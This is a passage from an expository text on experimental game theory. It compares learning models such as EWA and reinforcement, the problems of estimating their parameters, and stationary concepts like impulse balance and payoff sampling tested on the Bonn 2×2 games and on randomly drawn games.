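The mixed-equilibrium row uses Mookherjee and Sopher's four games. Self-tuning EWA predicts best there, but by a tiny margin. Over 960 choices, the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the actions players took was 23.7%, compared with 23.1% for weighted fictitious play, the worst model. Guessing at random among the four or six actions would give about 20.4%. Quantal response equilibrium, which involves no learning and predicts the same mixture in every round, scored 23.3%, so using a player's whole history improved on a fixed mixture by less than half a percentage point.

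The other rows show how much learning models can help when behaviour changes substantially over time. In the coordination game with two equilibria, players choose a number from 1 to 14 and groups end up near either 3 or 12, with the second paying about twice as much. All five groups whose first median was below 7 drifted to the low equilibrium, and all five that started above 7 reached the high one. A static model can't capture either shift, and EWA's log-likelihood is almost 350 better over only 315 choices. Reinforcement does badly in the beauty contest because only the winner of a round earns anything, so most players receive no reinforcement and the model learns far too slowly.

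With separate parameters for each game, EWA has a total log-likelihood of about −6,730 and self-tuning EWA about −6,850. When Camerer and colleagues let only $\lambda$ differ between games, EWA's log-likelihood fell to −7,100, while self-tuning EWA's was unchanged because $\lambda$ is the only parameter it estimates. This is good evidence that self-tuning EWA's functions capture some of the differences between games that EWA otherwise has to estimate. Ho and colleagues report that the 2007 version also does as well as EWA in games left out of the estimation.

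Camerer and colleagues worried that they had designed self-tuning EWA's functions to suit their seven games, so they announced at conferences in 2001 that they would analyse any data people sent them by the end of the year. When they wrote the paper, they had analysed one of the three data sets they received, which came from another beauty contest. EWA and weighted fictitious play both scored −279 and self-tuning EWA −309, ahead of reinforcement at −344. Self-tuning EWA still worked reasonably well, but a second beauty contest is a weak test of whether it suits other kinds of game and provides no evidence about mixed equilibria.

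In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong judge the theory by how much more people would have earned if they had followed its recommendations. For a completed session, this calculation has to treat the opponents' choices as fixed, although the opponents might have reacted if the player had chosen differently.

All these tests measure how well a model predicts the next choice. Camerer and colleagues considered simulating whole paths of play instead, and wrote that doing so had not changed their conclusions in several of their own studies. In the Bonn games, the two methods clearly lead to different conclusions. Chmura and colleagues compared each model's next-choice predictions with a demanding benchmark, which always predicts that people will choose each action as often as they actually did over the whole experiment. Because opponents changed every round, they had self-tuning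 EWA treat them all as one average player. Only self-tuning EWA and one other model beat the benchmark significantly, so self-tuning EWA must have picked up real changes over time. Yet when its simulated players learned from each other, the same model produced the nearly even splits described earlier.

### Players who know that others are learning

EWA players react to the past and never consider that their opponents are learning too. As a result, the model predicts slower convergence in the beauty contest than real players show. Suppose the target is 70% of the average and the last average was 40. A player who responds to the last round chooses 28. But if everyone does that, the next target will be 70% of 28, so a player who expects others to learn should choose about 20.

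Camerer and colleagues therefore added "sophisticated" players to the population. These players use the EWA equations to forecast what the others will do next, then apply the logit rule to the payoffs they expect. They also allow for other sophisticated players, whose numbers they may misjudge. The model reduces to ordinary EWA if nobody is sophisticated, and to quantal response equilibrium if everyone is and everyone knows it, because each player then responds to the others' actual probabilities. Adding sophisticated players substantially improved the fit in the beauty contest.

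In the running example, a sophisticated column player could exploit a row player who follows strict fictitious play. The row player chooses D until the share of Ls rises above 10/11. The column player can choose L until then, earning 9 per round, and switch to R in the round when the row player is about to choose U, earning 18. That R lowers the share of Ls, and the column player must choose L ten more times before the row player tries U again. Over each 11 rounds the column player averages 108/11, or about 9.8 points, compared with 8.9 in equilibrium. A row player who mixed with the logit rule would be harder to exploit, because the column player could not predict exactly when U was coming.

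The column player in this example never gives up anything, because each choice is also the best response in that round. In strategic teaching, by contrast, a player accepts a lower payoff now to change what the opponent learns and earn more in later rounds. Teaching requires sophisticated players who care about those rounds and will meet the same opponent again. Camerer and colleagues use it to explain how people build reputations, for example when a borrower repays early loans so that lenders will keep lending. In the Bonn experiment, where each student met one of four opponents at random, a student who tried to teach would have shared the benefit with three other people in the same role.

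## Whether choice data can tell the learning rules apart

A learning rule can fit people's choices better than other rules do even if nobody follows it. One reason is chance. Suppose one rule correctly gives L a probability of 0.55 in every round, and another gives it 0.50. The wrong rule will have the higher likelihood in about 44% of 40-round histories, and still in about 6% of 1,000-round histories.

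Researchers can check how well the usual statistical methods identify learning rules by applying them to simulated players whose rule is known. In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) did this for four methods of inferring learning rules from choices in matrix games. All four had difficulty telling which rule had produced the data. In a follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon concludes that typical tests have little power to reject incorrect models, so passing one is only weak evidence for a rule. The follow-up also reports an experiment, designed to collect other kinds of data, which suggests that people change their decision rule as they play, in which case a model with one fixed rule is wrong even if it fits well.

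### Similar average motion, different speeds

Some rules are hard to tell apart because they move play in nearly the same direction. *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) compares stochastic fictitious play with reinforcement learning that includes experimentation. On average, both follow a perturbed version of the replicator dynamic, an equation from evolutionary theory in which an action's share grows when it earns more than the average.

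The two-action case shows how this works. Let $p$ be the row player's probability of U, and let $r_U$ and $r_D$ be the average payoffs above the minimum from U and D, given how often the column player currently chooses L. For a reinforcement learner whose attractions sum to $S$, the average change in one round is approximately

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{S}\Big[p(1-p)(r_U - r_D) + \varepsilon\big((1-p)r_D - p\,r_U\big)\Big].$$

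For stochastic fictitious play with the logit rule and equal weight on all $t$ past rounds, it is

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{\lambda}{t+1}\Big[p(1-p)(r_U - r_D) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the replicator dynamic, which is the same in both equations. The second is the perturbation, which comes from experimentation in the reinforcement rule and from logit noise in stochastic fictitious play. Hopkins also shows that if a mixed equilibrium is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play, it is locally stable under the perturbed reinforcement rule.

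The factors in front of the brackets determine how fast each model learns. According to Hopkins, this speed is the main identifiable difference between the two models, and stochastic fictitious play is faster. In the running example, the row player's $S$ is about 1,850 after 200 rounds. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the same payoff difference then moves a stochastic fictitious player about 14 times as far as a reinforcement learner.

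The two learning rules can produce similar motion but different proportions of play. Their rest points are both close to the Nash equilibrium when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and $\lambda$ is large, but otherwise depend on the perturbations. The reinforcement rule's rest point is far from the observed proportions when $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but moves to about 9% for U and 68% for L when $\varepsilon = 0.025$. These shares are closer to the 7.9% and 69.0% observed in Bonn than the 4% and 71% that stochastic fictitious play gives with $\lambda = 1.5$.

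This would be a poor reason to prefer reinforcement. By a rough calculation, two reinforcement learners who start with an even split and an initial strength of 20 would still be choosing L only about 26% of the time at round 200. Stochastic fictitious play, starting from even beliefs worth one round of experience, would be within about four percentage points of its rest point by then. Comparing a rule's rest point with data from a 200-round experiment therefore only makes sense if the rule gets there within 200 rounds. Speed isn't decisive evidence either, because a modeller can speed up later reinforcement learning by adding forgetting.

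Reinforcement and belief models also made qualitatively similar predictions in games more complex than simple matrix games. *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games* (Feltovich, 2000) studied games with several stages and players with different information, and both types of model predicted that play would cycle around the Nash equilibrium.

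### How much data the parameters need

Even a researcher who knows the right rule may not be able to estimate its parameters. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, examined EWA in matching pennies, where one player wins 4 if their actions match and the other wins 4 if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time.

In EWA, apart from the division by $N$, a win in matching pennies raises the log odds of the winning action by $4\lambda$, and a loss raises those of the other action by $4\lambda\delta$. The weight on foregone payoffs, $\delta$, is therefore the ratio of a player's reaction to losing to their reaction to winning. If people play close to equilibrium, both reactions are close to zero and almost any ratio would fit the data. At $\lambda = 0$, $\delta$ cannot be estimated at all. Because $\delta$ separates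 reinforcement from belief learning, Ichimura and Bracht conclude that matching pennies may be a bad game for comparing the two within EWA, unless play stays away from equilibrium.

They then simulated players who followed EWA's reinforcement special case and estimated its parameters by maximum likelihood, repeating this 100 times for each sample size. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated discount rate $\varphi$ when the true $\lambda$ was 0.2 and players had no initial preference.

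| Simulated data | True $\varphi$ = 0.2 | True $\varphi$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pair, 50 rounds | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 1 pair, 200 rounds | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 1 pair, 500 rounds | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 5 pairs, 40 rounds | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 10 pairs, 40 rounds | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 40 pairs, 40 rounds | 0.06 | 0.01 |

One pair playing 200 rounds makes as many choices as five pairs playing 40 rounds each, and the two samples give similarly good estimates of $\varphi$. The five pairs give better estimates of players' initial preference between the actions. When $\varphi$ was 0.2 and the true preference was zero, the estimates averaged 0.03 with five pairs and −25.7 with one. Extra rounds hardly help because the initial preference soon stops affecting choices. Ichimura and Bracht therefore recommend experiments with more players and fewer rounds.

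That advice depends on all players having the same parameters, as their simulated players did. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, instead estimated EWA separately for each of 14 simulated players, in a coordination game and a game that players can solve by ruling out dominated actions. They fixed $\rho$ and $N(0)$ at their true values because they could not estimate them with reasonable precision.

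With 30 rounds, the numerical search often failed to converge, and the estimates were poor even when it converged. For one player in the coordination game, the true values of $\varphi$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ were all 0.5, but the maximum likelihood estimates averaged 0.33, 0.54 and 0.89. With 1,000 rounds, the averages were within about 0.01 of the true values. The estimates began to look reasonably precise only at around 500 rounds, far more than most experiments have.

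Estimates of $\lambda$ are biased upward because a player who sometimes chooses the worse action may, by chance, never do so in the data. A player who chooses the better of two actions 95% of the time has a 21% chance of never choosing the worse one in 30 rounds. The best-fitting $\lambda$ is then infinite, and no underestimate is large enough to offset it.

### When players differ

*Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) shows that pooling many players' choices to get more data, and fitting one set of parameters to all of them, can severely bias the comparison between learning rules, usually in favour of reinforcement learning.

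Suppose half the column players choose L 90% of the time and the other half choose it 50% of the time. Nobody learns anything. Overall, L has a share of 70%, about the same as in the running example. Someone who has just chosen L is more likely to be the first type, with probability $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$. The probability that this person chooses L again is

$$0.64 \times 0.9 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \approx 0.76.$$

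The probability that a player chooses L after R is only 0.57, so a player's last choice predicts the next one, as it would if people reinforced whatever they had chosen.

A reinforcement model can capture this pattern because it uses each player's own past choices, whereas a pooled belief model makes the same prediction for any two players who have seen the same moves by their opponents. In the example, always predicting 70% for L gives an average log-likelihood of −0.611 per choice. Using the player's last choice improves it to −0.593, and knowing each player's type would improve it to −0.509.

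The same bias arises within EWA, where a player's own past choices affect the attractions only when $\delta < 1$. Pooled estimation may therefore produce a low $\delta$ even if every player gives full weight to foregone payoffs. Wilcox finds the bias both in comparisons of fit and in estimates of how much each kind of learning contributes to a hybrid model. The bias makes the low estimates of $\delta$ in games with mixed equilibria hard to interpret and casts some doubt on the good results for reinforcement in those games.

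Comparing the models player by player helps tell them apart. Nyarko and Schotter scored several models' next-choice predictions for each of their 28 players in fixed pairs. The average squared error was 0.198 for EWA, 0.206 for discounted beliefs with an estimated $\gamma$, 0.228 for fictitious play and 0.247 for reinforcement. Always predicting 50–50 would score 0.25. Discounted beliefs beat reinforcement for 25 of the 28 players, both in predicting choices and in predicting changes from one round to the next. If reinforcement's good record elsewhere reflected how people learn, one would expect the opposite. However, the comparison was uneven because the reinforcement rule had no sensitivity parameter to adjust, while EWA had six parameters in this game. Simulations by Cabrales and García-Fontes also give little reason to trust estimates for any one player based on 60 choices.

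A compromise is to let parameters vary between players but estimate only their distribution. Cabrales and García-Fontes tried this with ten simulated sessions of 30 rounds each, letting one parameter vary. The average estimates were almost exactly right, but the estimates of the distribution's shape were still imprecise. They had assumed the correct type of distribution, which a researcher with real data would have to guess. According to Wilcox, this method reduces the bias even when the assumed distribution is wrong.

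### How the score changes the ranking

The ranking of models also depends on how researchers score them, even on the same choice data. Suppose a player chooses L in 95 of 100 rounds. One model gives L a probability of 0.95 in every round. Another gives a probability of 0.999 to whichever action it predicts, and is right in 97 rounds. The second model has the lower mean squared error, 0.030 compared with 0.048, but the first has the better log-likelihood, −19.9 compared with −20.8, because log-likelihood penalizes the second model's three confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does.

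In real data, Nyarko and Schotter found that EWA predicted choices slightly better than discounted beliefs did but predicted changes less well, with a squared error of 0.477 compared with 0.436. Neither difference is strong evidence, because their tests found no consistent differences between these models. One player accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in predicting changes, with an error of 0.93 under EWA and 0.13 under discounted beliefs.

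A model whose predictions are 0.2 too high in every round scores worse on choices but not on changes. A model that always predicts the same probability may do reasonably well on choices, but its error on changes equals the share of rounds in which the player switches. Fictitious play's error of 0.51 on changes is about what such a constant model would get for a player who switches half the time.

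Researchers can also choose between scoring round-by-round predictions and scoring whole simulated paths. Ichimura and Bracht compared both on simulated reinforcement learners. With ten pairs, 40 rounds and a true $\varphi$ of 0.2, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.12 for one-step likelihood and 0.30 for squared error along the whole path. When they averaged the simulated and observed choices over blocks of ten rounds, much as Erev and Roth did for their twelve games, the standard deviation rose to 0.42. Averaging discards the order of choices within a block, which contains much of the information about how quickly players forget. Whole-path methods, however, estimated initial preferences more accurately.

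These results favour one-step likelihood for recovering the parameters of a correct model, but they do not show that it is the best way to choose a model for predicting proportions of play. If every available rule is somewhat wrong, the parameters that best predict the next choice may produce bad simulations, as happened with self-tuning EWA in the Bonn games. A researcher who wants to predict proportions then has good reason to score simulated proportions directly, even though the resulting parameters are less informative about how people learn.

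Different studies can support different models without contradicting each other. Cabrales and García-Fontes cite a 2000 paper by Ido Erev and Ernan Haruvy, which found that which learning model seems to explain the data best depends on the criterion. Cabrales and García-Fontes add that it also matters whether a model may use different parameters in each game.

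## Impulse balance, payoff sampling and a test of five predictions of long-run play

If learning eventually settles down, a researcher can predict how often people will choose each action in the long run without simulating how they learn, by solving for the proportions at which play stops changing. Selten and Chmura call a theory of this kind a stationary concept. Examples are Nash equilibrium, action-sampling equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium. Selten and Chmura point out that simulations depend on many details of the learning model. In a complicated setting, it can also take a huge number of simulations to find out how a change in payoffs affects play, whereas a researcher using a stationary concept may be able to work this out with algebra. However, stationary concepts do not predict play in the early rounds.

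### Impulse balance equilibrium

Impulse balance equilibrium grew out of learning direction theory, which Reinhard Selten developed with several colleagues from 1986 onwards. Chmura and colleagues repeat Selten's example of an archer shooting at a tree trunk, who aims further left after missing to the right, and vice versa. The theory predicts the direction in which people adjust after seeing what would have worked better, but not how far.

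In a 2×2 game, a player adjusts the probability of choosing one of the two actions. If the row player chooses U and then sees that D would have paid more, the player receives an "impulse" towards D equal to the difference between the two payoffs. There is no impulse if U was the better choice. Under reinforcement learning, the adjustment depends instead on how much the player earned. In impulse balance equilibrium, each player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal.

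The concept also includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A player's security level is the most the player can guarantee with a single action. In the running example, D always pays the row player at least 9 while U may pay 0, so the row player's security level is 9. The column player can guarantee 8 with either action. Any shortfall below a player's security level is a loss, and losses count double. Selten and Chmura justify the doubling by arguing that a player who falls below the security level has two reasons to regret the choice: the other action would have paid more, and the player could have avoided the loss for certain.

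Halving all gains above the security level has the same effect as doubling losses, because only the ratio between impulses matters. The running example then becomes:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 9.5, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **D** | 9, 8.5 | 9.5, 8 |

The row player receives an impulse of 9.5 towards D at UR and one of 0.5 towards U at DL. The column player receives an impulse of 5 towards R at UL and one of 0.5 towards L at DR. With $p$ as the probability of U and $q$ as the probability of L, the two balance equations are

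$$9.5\,p(1-q) = 0.5\,(1-p)q, \qquad 5\,pq = 0.5\,(1-p)(1-q).$$

For the general solution, let $c$ be the row player's impulse towards U divided by the impulse towards D, and let $d$ be the column player's impulse towards R divided by the impulse towards L. Dividing the first equation by $(1-p)(1-q)$ shows that the odds of U are $c$ times the odds of L. Dividing the second in the same way shows that the two odds multiplied together equal $1/d$. The odds of L are therefore $1/\sqrt{cd}$ and those of U are $\sqrt{c/d}$, which gives

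$$p = \frac{\sqrt{c}}{\sqrt{c}+\sqrt{d}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{cd}}.$$

Here $c = 1/19$ and $d = 10$, so U has a probability of 0.068 and L a probability of 0.580.

The square roots in impulse balance give both players' payoffs equal influence on the odds of L. In a Nash equilibrium of the transformed game, those odds would be 19 to 1 and would depend only on the row player's payoffs. The column player's own gains favour R by 10 to 1. The impulse balance odds of L are the geometric mean of 19 and 1/10, about 1.4 to 1. Raising the row player's payoff at UL from 10 to 12 increases U's probability from 0.068 to 0.112 and lowers L's from 0.58 to 0.44.

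Loss aversion affects only the row player in this game, since the column player always earns at least 8. Without loss aversion, impulse balance would predict 0.091 for U and exactly 0.5 for L. The row player's fear of getting 0 makes U rarer, which gives the column player less reason to choose R.

A player who balances impulses does not maximize anything. Suppose a player earns 1 point for matching the opponent's action and nothing otherwise, and the opponent chooses L 70% of the time whatever happens. Always choosing L would earn the most points, but impulses balance when the player also chooses L 70% of the time, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

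### Payoff-sampling equilibrium

In 1998, Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed that players sample their own actions rather than their opponent's. A player tries each action several times, adds up the payoffs from each and chooses the action with the higher total. In equilibrium, these choices reproduce the proportions of play that determined the samples. Osborne and Rubinstein did not say how to break ties, so Selten and Chmura added a coin toss. They found that six trials of each action fitted their data best.

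In the running example, suppose $k$ of the row player's six trials of U meet L, as do $j$ of the six trials of D. The totals are $10k$ for U and $60 - j$ for D. U can win only if all six of its trials met L, and even then there is a tie if none of D's did. The same calculation for the column player gives

$$p = q^6\left[1 - \tfrac12(1-q)^6\right], \qquad q = (1-p)^6\left[1 - \tfrac12 p^6\right].$$

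The solution is 0.071 for U and 0.643 for L. The terms in square brackets hardly affect the solution, and without them these are the equations for action sampling with a sample of six. The two models nearly coincide here because D gives the row player 9 or 10 and L gives the column player 8 or 9. A player learns little from trying such a safe action, so the choice depends almost entirely on the trials of the risky one.

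In other games, sampling payoffs and sampling opponents' actions can lead to very different predictions. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) applies payoff sampling to a game in which defecting always earns more than cooperating. Suppose two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 11 and the cooperator gets 0. Nearly everyone defects, and a newcomer tries each action twice, then chooses the one with the higher total. Two trials of defection usually earn 2 in total. If one trial of cooperation meets a cooperator, cooperation earns 10, so the newcomer cooperates. When a small share $\varepsilon$ of people cooperate, this happens with probability about $2\varepsilon$, so cooperation spreads. Someone who sampled opponents' actions and looked up the payoffs would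 always defect.

Payoff sampling suits players who see only their own payoffs. Impulse balance and action sampling also require players to know the payoff table and the other player's choices.

### The Bonn experiment

Selten and Chmura tested five concepts on the twelve games described at the start: Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium, action sampling, payoff sampling and impulse balance. The 864 students formed 108 groups, twelve for each of the six constant-sum games and six for each of the others. Selten and Chmura avoided games with equilibria close to an even split, because every reasonable theory makes the same prediction there. They had developed action sampling and impulse balance using two pilot games, so they left those games out of the comparison.

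The published mean squared distances, averaged over the twelve games, were 0.0096 for impulse balance, 0.0101 for payoff sampling, 0.0118 for action sampling, 0.0276 for quantal response and 0.0320 for the Nash equilibrium. The unavoidable spread between groups playing the same game accounts for 0.0059 of each figure.

Selten and Chmura's tests could not separate payoff sampling from its neighbours in the ranking but confirmed the order of the other four concepts. Selten and Chmura considered the most important result that all three newer concepts clearly beat quantal response and Nash. The best-fitting sensitivity parameter for quantal response, $\lambda = 8.84$, was so high that the concept's predictions were almost the same as the Nash equilibrium's. In the running example, quantal response gave L a probability of 0.882.

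### The correction

That value of $\lambda$ was a mistake, which Brunner, Camerer and Goeree corrected in their 2011 comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*. They found that the Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and that the other four concepts fit about equally well. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, lists the corrected parameters as 1.05 for $\lambda$, 12 for the action sample and 6 for the payoff samples. These values give the following predictions for the running example.

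| Concept | U | L | Squared distance from observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 0.068 | 0.580 | 0.0123 |
| Payoff sampling, six trials each | 0.071 | 0.643 | 0.0023 |
| Action sampling, sample of 12 | 0.090 | 0.705 | 0.0003 |
| Quantal response, $\lambda = 1.05$ | 0.042 | 0.638 | 0.0041 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.0481 |
| **Observed** | **0.079** | **0.690** | |

Impulse balance, the original winner, is the least accurate of the four behavioural concepts in this game, but one game is a poor basis for a ranking. The next table shows the squared distance between predicted and average observed proportions, without the spread between groups. The first column uses the errors published in 2008. The other columns are recalculated from the corrected predictions and proportions in Chmura and colleagues' later paper, with $\lambda = 1.05$ for quantal response. The payoff sampling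 predictions are still those from 2008.

| Concept | 2008, all games | Corrected, all games | Corrected, constant-sum | Corrected, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Payoff sampling | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Action sampling | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Quantal response | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

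The correction removes more than three-quarters of quantal response's error but barely changes Nash equilibrium's. After the correction, Nash predictions typically differ from the observed proportion by about 11 percentage points, and those of the other four concepts by 4 or 5.

### What remained in dispute

In their 2011 reply, Selten and Chmura called it an exaggeration to treat the four concepts as equally good. They compared the concepts again with a permutation test, which makes fewer assumptions than their original test. Over all games, payoff sampling was significantly better than quantal response at the 5% level, and action sampling was at the 10% level. Quantal response was never significantly better than any of the three newer concepts. Impulse balance was significantly better than both sampling concepts in the non-constant-sum games but significantly worse in the constant-sum games.

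Significance at the 10% level is weak evidence, particularly with this many comparisons. The advantage of payoff sampling over quantal response in constant-sum games has much stronger statistical support, but it reduces the typical prediction error by about one percentage point. That difference would rarely matter to someone predicting the results of a new experiment.

A second disagreement concerned loss aversion, which only impulse balance includes. Brunner and colleagues tested the concepts on older experiments and found that the other behavioural concepts outperformed impulse balance once they too included loss aversion. One of those experiments was a matching pennies game by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey. Impulse balance at first predicted play in this game much better than the other concepts, but action sampling, payoff sampling and quantal response all predicted it slightly better than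 impulse balance when they used payoffs transformed for loss aversion.

Selten and Chmura replied that this did not hold in general. In the Bonn games, the same transformation worsened the predictions of Nash and both sampling concepts. It made no significant difference overall to the predictions of quantal response, which got worse in constant-sum games and better in the others. Loss aversion therefore can't be the only reason impulse balance does well, though it clearly contributes. In the running example, removing loss aversion would triple impulse balance's squared error, from about 0.012 to 0.036.

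The two sides also disagreed about the value of having no free parameter. Brunner and colleagues found it attractive in theory but limiting in empirical work. Selten and Chmura considered it an advantage because a concept without parameters makes a definite prediction before anyone collects data. They noted that the critics' own estimates of $\lambda$ ranged from 0, which means choosing either action with equal probability, to 3.62 across four analyses of simple 2×2 games. The best number of payoff trials ranged from 1 to 6.

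The variation in these estimates is the best argument for impulse balance. Predicting play in a new game with quantal response requires choosing $\lambda$ in advance, and the Bonn data are less useful for this than they appear. In all twelve games, each player's two payoff differences add up to 11 points, as in the running example (1 and 10). A single $\lambda$ could therefore fit all twelve reasonably well and still fit games with larger or smaller payoffs badly. Impulse balance and the sampling concepts don't have this problem, because multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves their predictions unchanged.

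### Same best responses, different play

Selten and Chmura made each of the other six games from a constant-sum game by adding a fixed number to the row player's payoffs against R and to the column player's payoffs against U. The running example's partner adds 4:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 10, 12 | 4, 22 |
| **D** | 9, 9 | 14, 8 |

Each player still gains or loses the same amount by switching actions. The Nash equilibrium, action sampling and quantal response depend only on these gains and losses, so they make the same predictions for both games. But the students' use of U rose from 7.9% to 14.1% and their use of L fell from 69.0% to 56.4%. The change in L is more than three times its standard error.

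Impulse balance's predictions change because the row player's loss at UR, relative to the security level, is now 5 points instead of 9. It correctly predicts more U (0.104) but wrongly predicts more L (0.634). Payoff sampling gets both directions wrong. Over all six pairs of games, U was 4.4 percentage points more common in the non-constant-sum game, close to the 5.3 that impulse balance predicts. L was 1.2 percentage points less common, whereas impulse balance predicts an increase of 2.7.

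Players may also have been trying to help each other. In the altered games, a row player who chooses U gives the column player extra points, and a column player who chooses R does the same for the row player. Selten and Chmura had relied heavily on constant-sum games because many participants in a pilot game reported trying to cooperate. Cooperation would explain why both U and R became more common in the running example's partner game. But R became more common in only three of the six pairs, so cooperation is at best part of the explanation.

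### Why such different concepts agree

In *A Correction and Re-Examination of "Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 x 2 Games"*, the 2009 version of their critique, Brunner and colleagues called it surprising that four such different models were so close in accuracy. Action sampling and quantal response are close partly because they add similar amounts of noise. When column players choose L 69% of the time, a row player who samples 12 actions estimates the payoff difference between U and D with an error that has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The logit rule with $\lambda = 1.05$ is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points to the same difference.

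However, sampling error shrinks when the opponent nearly always does the same thing, while logit noise does not. For a column player facing a row player who chooses U 7.9% of the time, sampling error is about 0.9 points and logit noise is still 1.7. Osawa analyses players who have both kinds of noise. If both become small at comparable rates near a completely mixed equilibrium, their combined effect approaches that of normally distributed sampling error plus the random payoff shocks behind the logit rule. This result is theoretical, and measuring how much of each kind of noise people's choices contain would take new experiments.

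### Later tests

Noti used the concepts to infer one of a game's eight payoffs from the other seven and the observed proportions of play in the Bonn data. In the running example, the row player's true payoff at UL is 10. Column players chose L 69% of the time, which would imply a payoff of 13.5 if players were in a Nash equilibrium. The impulse balance equation gives 9.7 and the logit equation gives 10.1.

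Across all payoffs and all 108 groups, the root mean squared error was 3.41 points for Nash, 2.82 for quantal response, 2.81 for impulse balance, 2.59 for payoff sampling and 2.39 for action sampling. Both sampling concepts were significantly more accurate than impulse balance, but not than quantal response. A method that doesn't assume equilibrium had a slightly lower error, 2.32. It assumes only that people tend to end up with little regret, meaning that they could not have earned much more by choosing one action throughout. These errors support the sampling concepts to some extent, but they aren't independent evidence, because the sample sizes and $\lambda$ were estimated from the same data.

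Tests on new games have mostly compared impulse balance with equilibrium predictions. With more than two actions, the concept requires that the expected impulses towards each action equal those away from it. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2014), in *Generalized impulse balance*, ran experiments with 26 3×3 games, 12 of them completely mixed. Generalized impulse balance was closer to the data than the Nash equilibrium in every one. However, all four behavioural concepts predicted play better than Nash in the Bonn games, so this result does little to show that impulse balance is better than sampling or quantal response.

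Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) returned to learning direction theory in an experiment on "Selten's Horse", a game that theorists use to illustrate trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in which strategies must remain sensible even if other players occasionally make mistakes. They found very little support for that equilibrium, and learning direction theory described the pattern of play much better. Yet the theory predicts that players will move towards the impulse balance point, which in this game was itself one of the perfect equilibria. The theory therefore did better because it described how people adjusted, which a prediction of the final proportions leaves out.

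All of the Bonn results come from random matching. Selten and Chmura suggest that two people who play a zero-sum game against each other a hundred times will worry more about being predictable, which could bring them closer to the Nash equilibrium. They cite Barry O'Neill's experiment, in which equilibrium predicted proportions far better than reinforcement learning did, and Mark Walker and John Wooders's study of serves at Wimbledon.

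## Predicting proportions of play in new games

Researchers chose the games in the Bonn experiment and in the older experiments that Erev and Roth had collected, so a theory's average error on those games is a poor guide to its error on a new game. In 2007, Erev and colleagues published an experiment with randomly selected games.

### Forty games drawn at random

Both players chose A or B, and each cell of the table gave the row player's chance of winning 4 cents; otherwise the column player won them. Erev and colleagues drew the four chances independently and uniformly from the whole percentages 0 to 100, and kept a game if its only equilibrium was completely mixed. About a third of such draws qualify. Because each round has a single prize, the better action is always the one with the higher chance of winning, so the equilibrium prediction needs no estimate of risk aversion.

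Fixed, anonymous pairs each played one game for 500 rounds. Players knew the four chances, and after each round they learned their opponent's choice and whether they had won. Thirty games had one pair each, and Erev and colleagues used them to estimate the models' parameters. The other ten games had nine pairs each, three each in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh, and served as an out-of-sample test.

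When the test games are selected at random, a model's average error on them estimates its error on the next game drawn the same way, and researchers cannot choose games that suit a theory they prefer. But the estimate applies only to games drawn this way, and constant-sum games with evenly spread payoffs may not be typical of the situations people face outside the laboratory.

One of the ten test games shows how far off the equilibrium prediction can be. The numbers are the row player's percentage chances of winning.

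| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 73 | 74 |
| **B** | 87 | 20 |

In equilibrium the row player chooses A 99% of the time and the column player chooses A 79% of the time. In the nine pairs, row players chose A 84% of the time and column players 36%. When the row player chooses A, the column player's choice hardly matters, because A wins 27% of the time and B wins 26%. When the row player chooses B, the column player wins 13% of the time with A and 80% with B. Since row players chose B in 16% of rounds, B was the better action for column players, winning about 35% of the time compared with 25% for A. In equilibrium column players mostly choose A only because row players almost never choose B. A moderate number of mistakes by row players thus leads to a 43-point error in the prediction for column players. Impulse balance, with losses counted double, predicts that row players choose A 96% of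 the time and column players 24%, which is off by about 12 points for each.

### How many observed pairs a model is worth

Erev and colleagues also wanted a better way to judge approximations. Barry O'Neill had reported that people played close to equilibrium in his 4×4 game. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal then showed that statistical tests on his data rejected the equilibrium, and O'Neill replied that a theory can be inexact and still be close. A statistical test can't settle that argument, because with enough data it will reject any theory that isn't exactly right.

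Their solution was to compare a model with the obvious alternative of watching some people play the game and assuming that the next pair will do the same. Suppose that pairs vary around a game's true average with variance $\sigma^2$ and that the model's prediction misses that average by $b$. The model's expected squared error for a new pair is then $\sigma^2 + b^2$. Predicting with the average of $m$ earlier pairs instead gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/m$, because their average also differs from the true average by chance. The two methods are equally good when $m = \sigma^2/b^2$.

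The model's mean squared error on the test games, $M$, estimates $\sigma^2 + b^2$. The variance between pairs who played the same game, $S^2$, estimates $\sigma^2$. Substituting these gives the equivalent number of observations, or ENO:

$$\text{ENO} = \frac{S^2}{M - S^2}.$$

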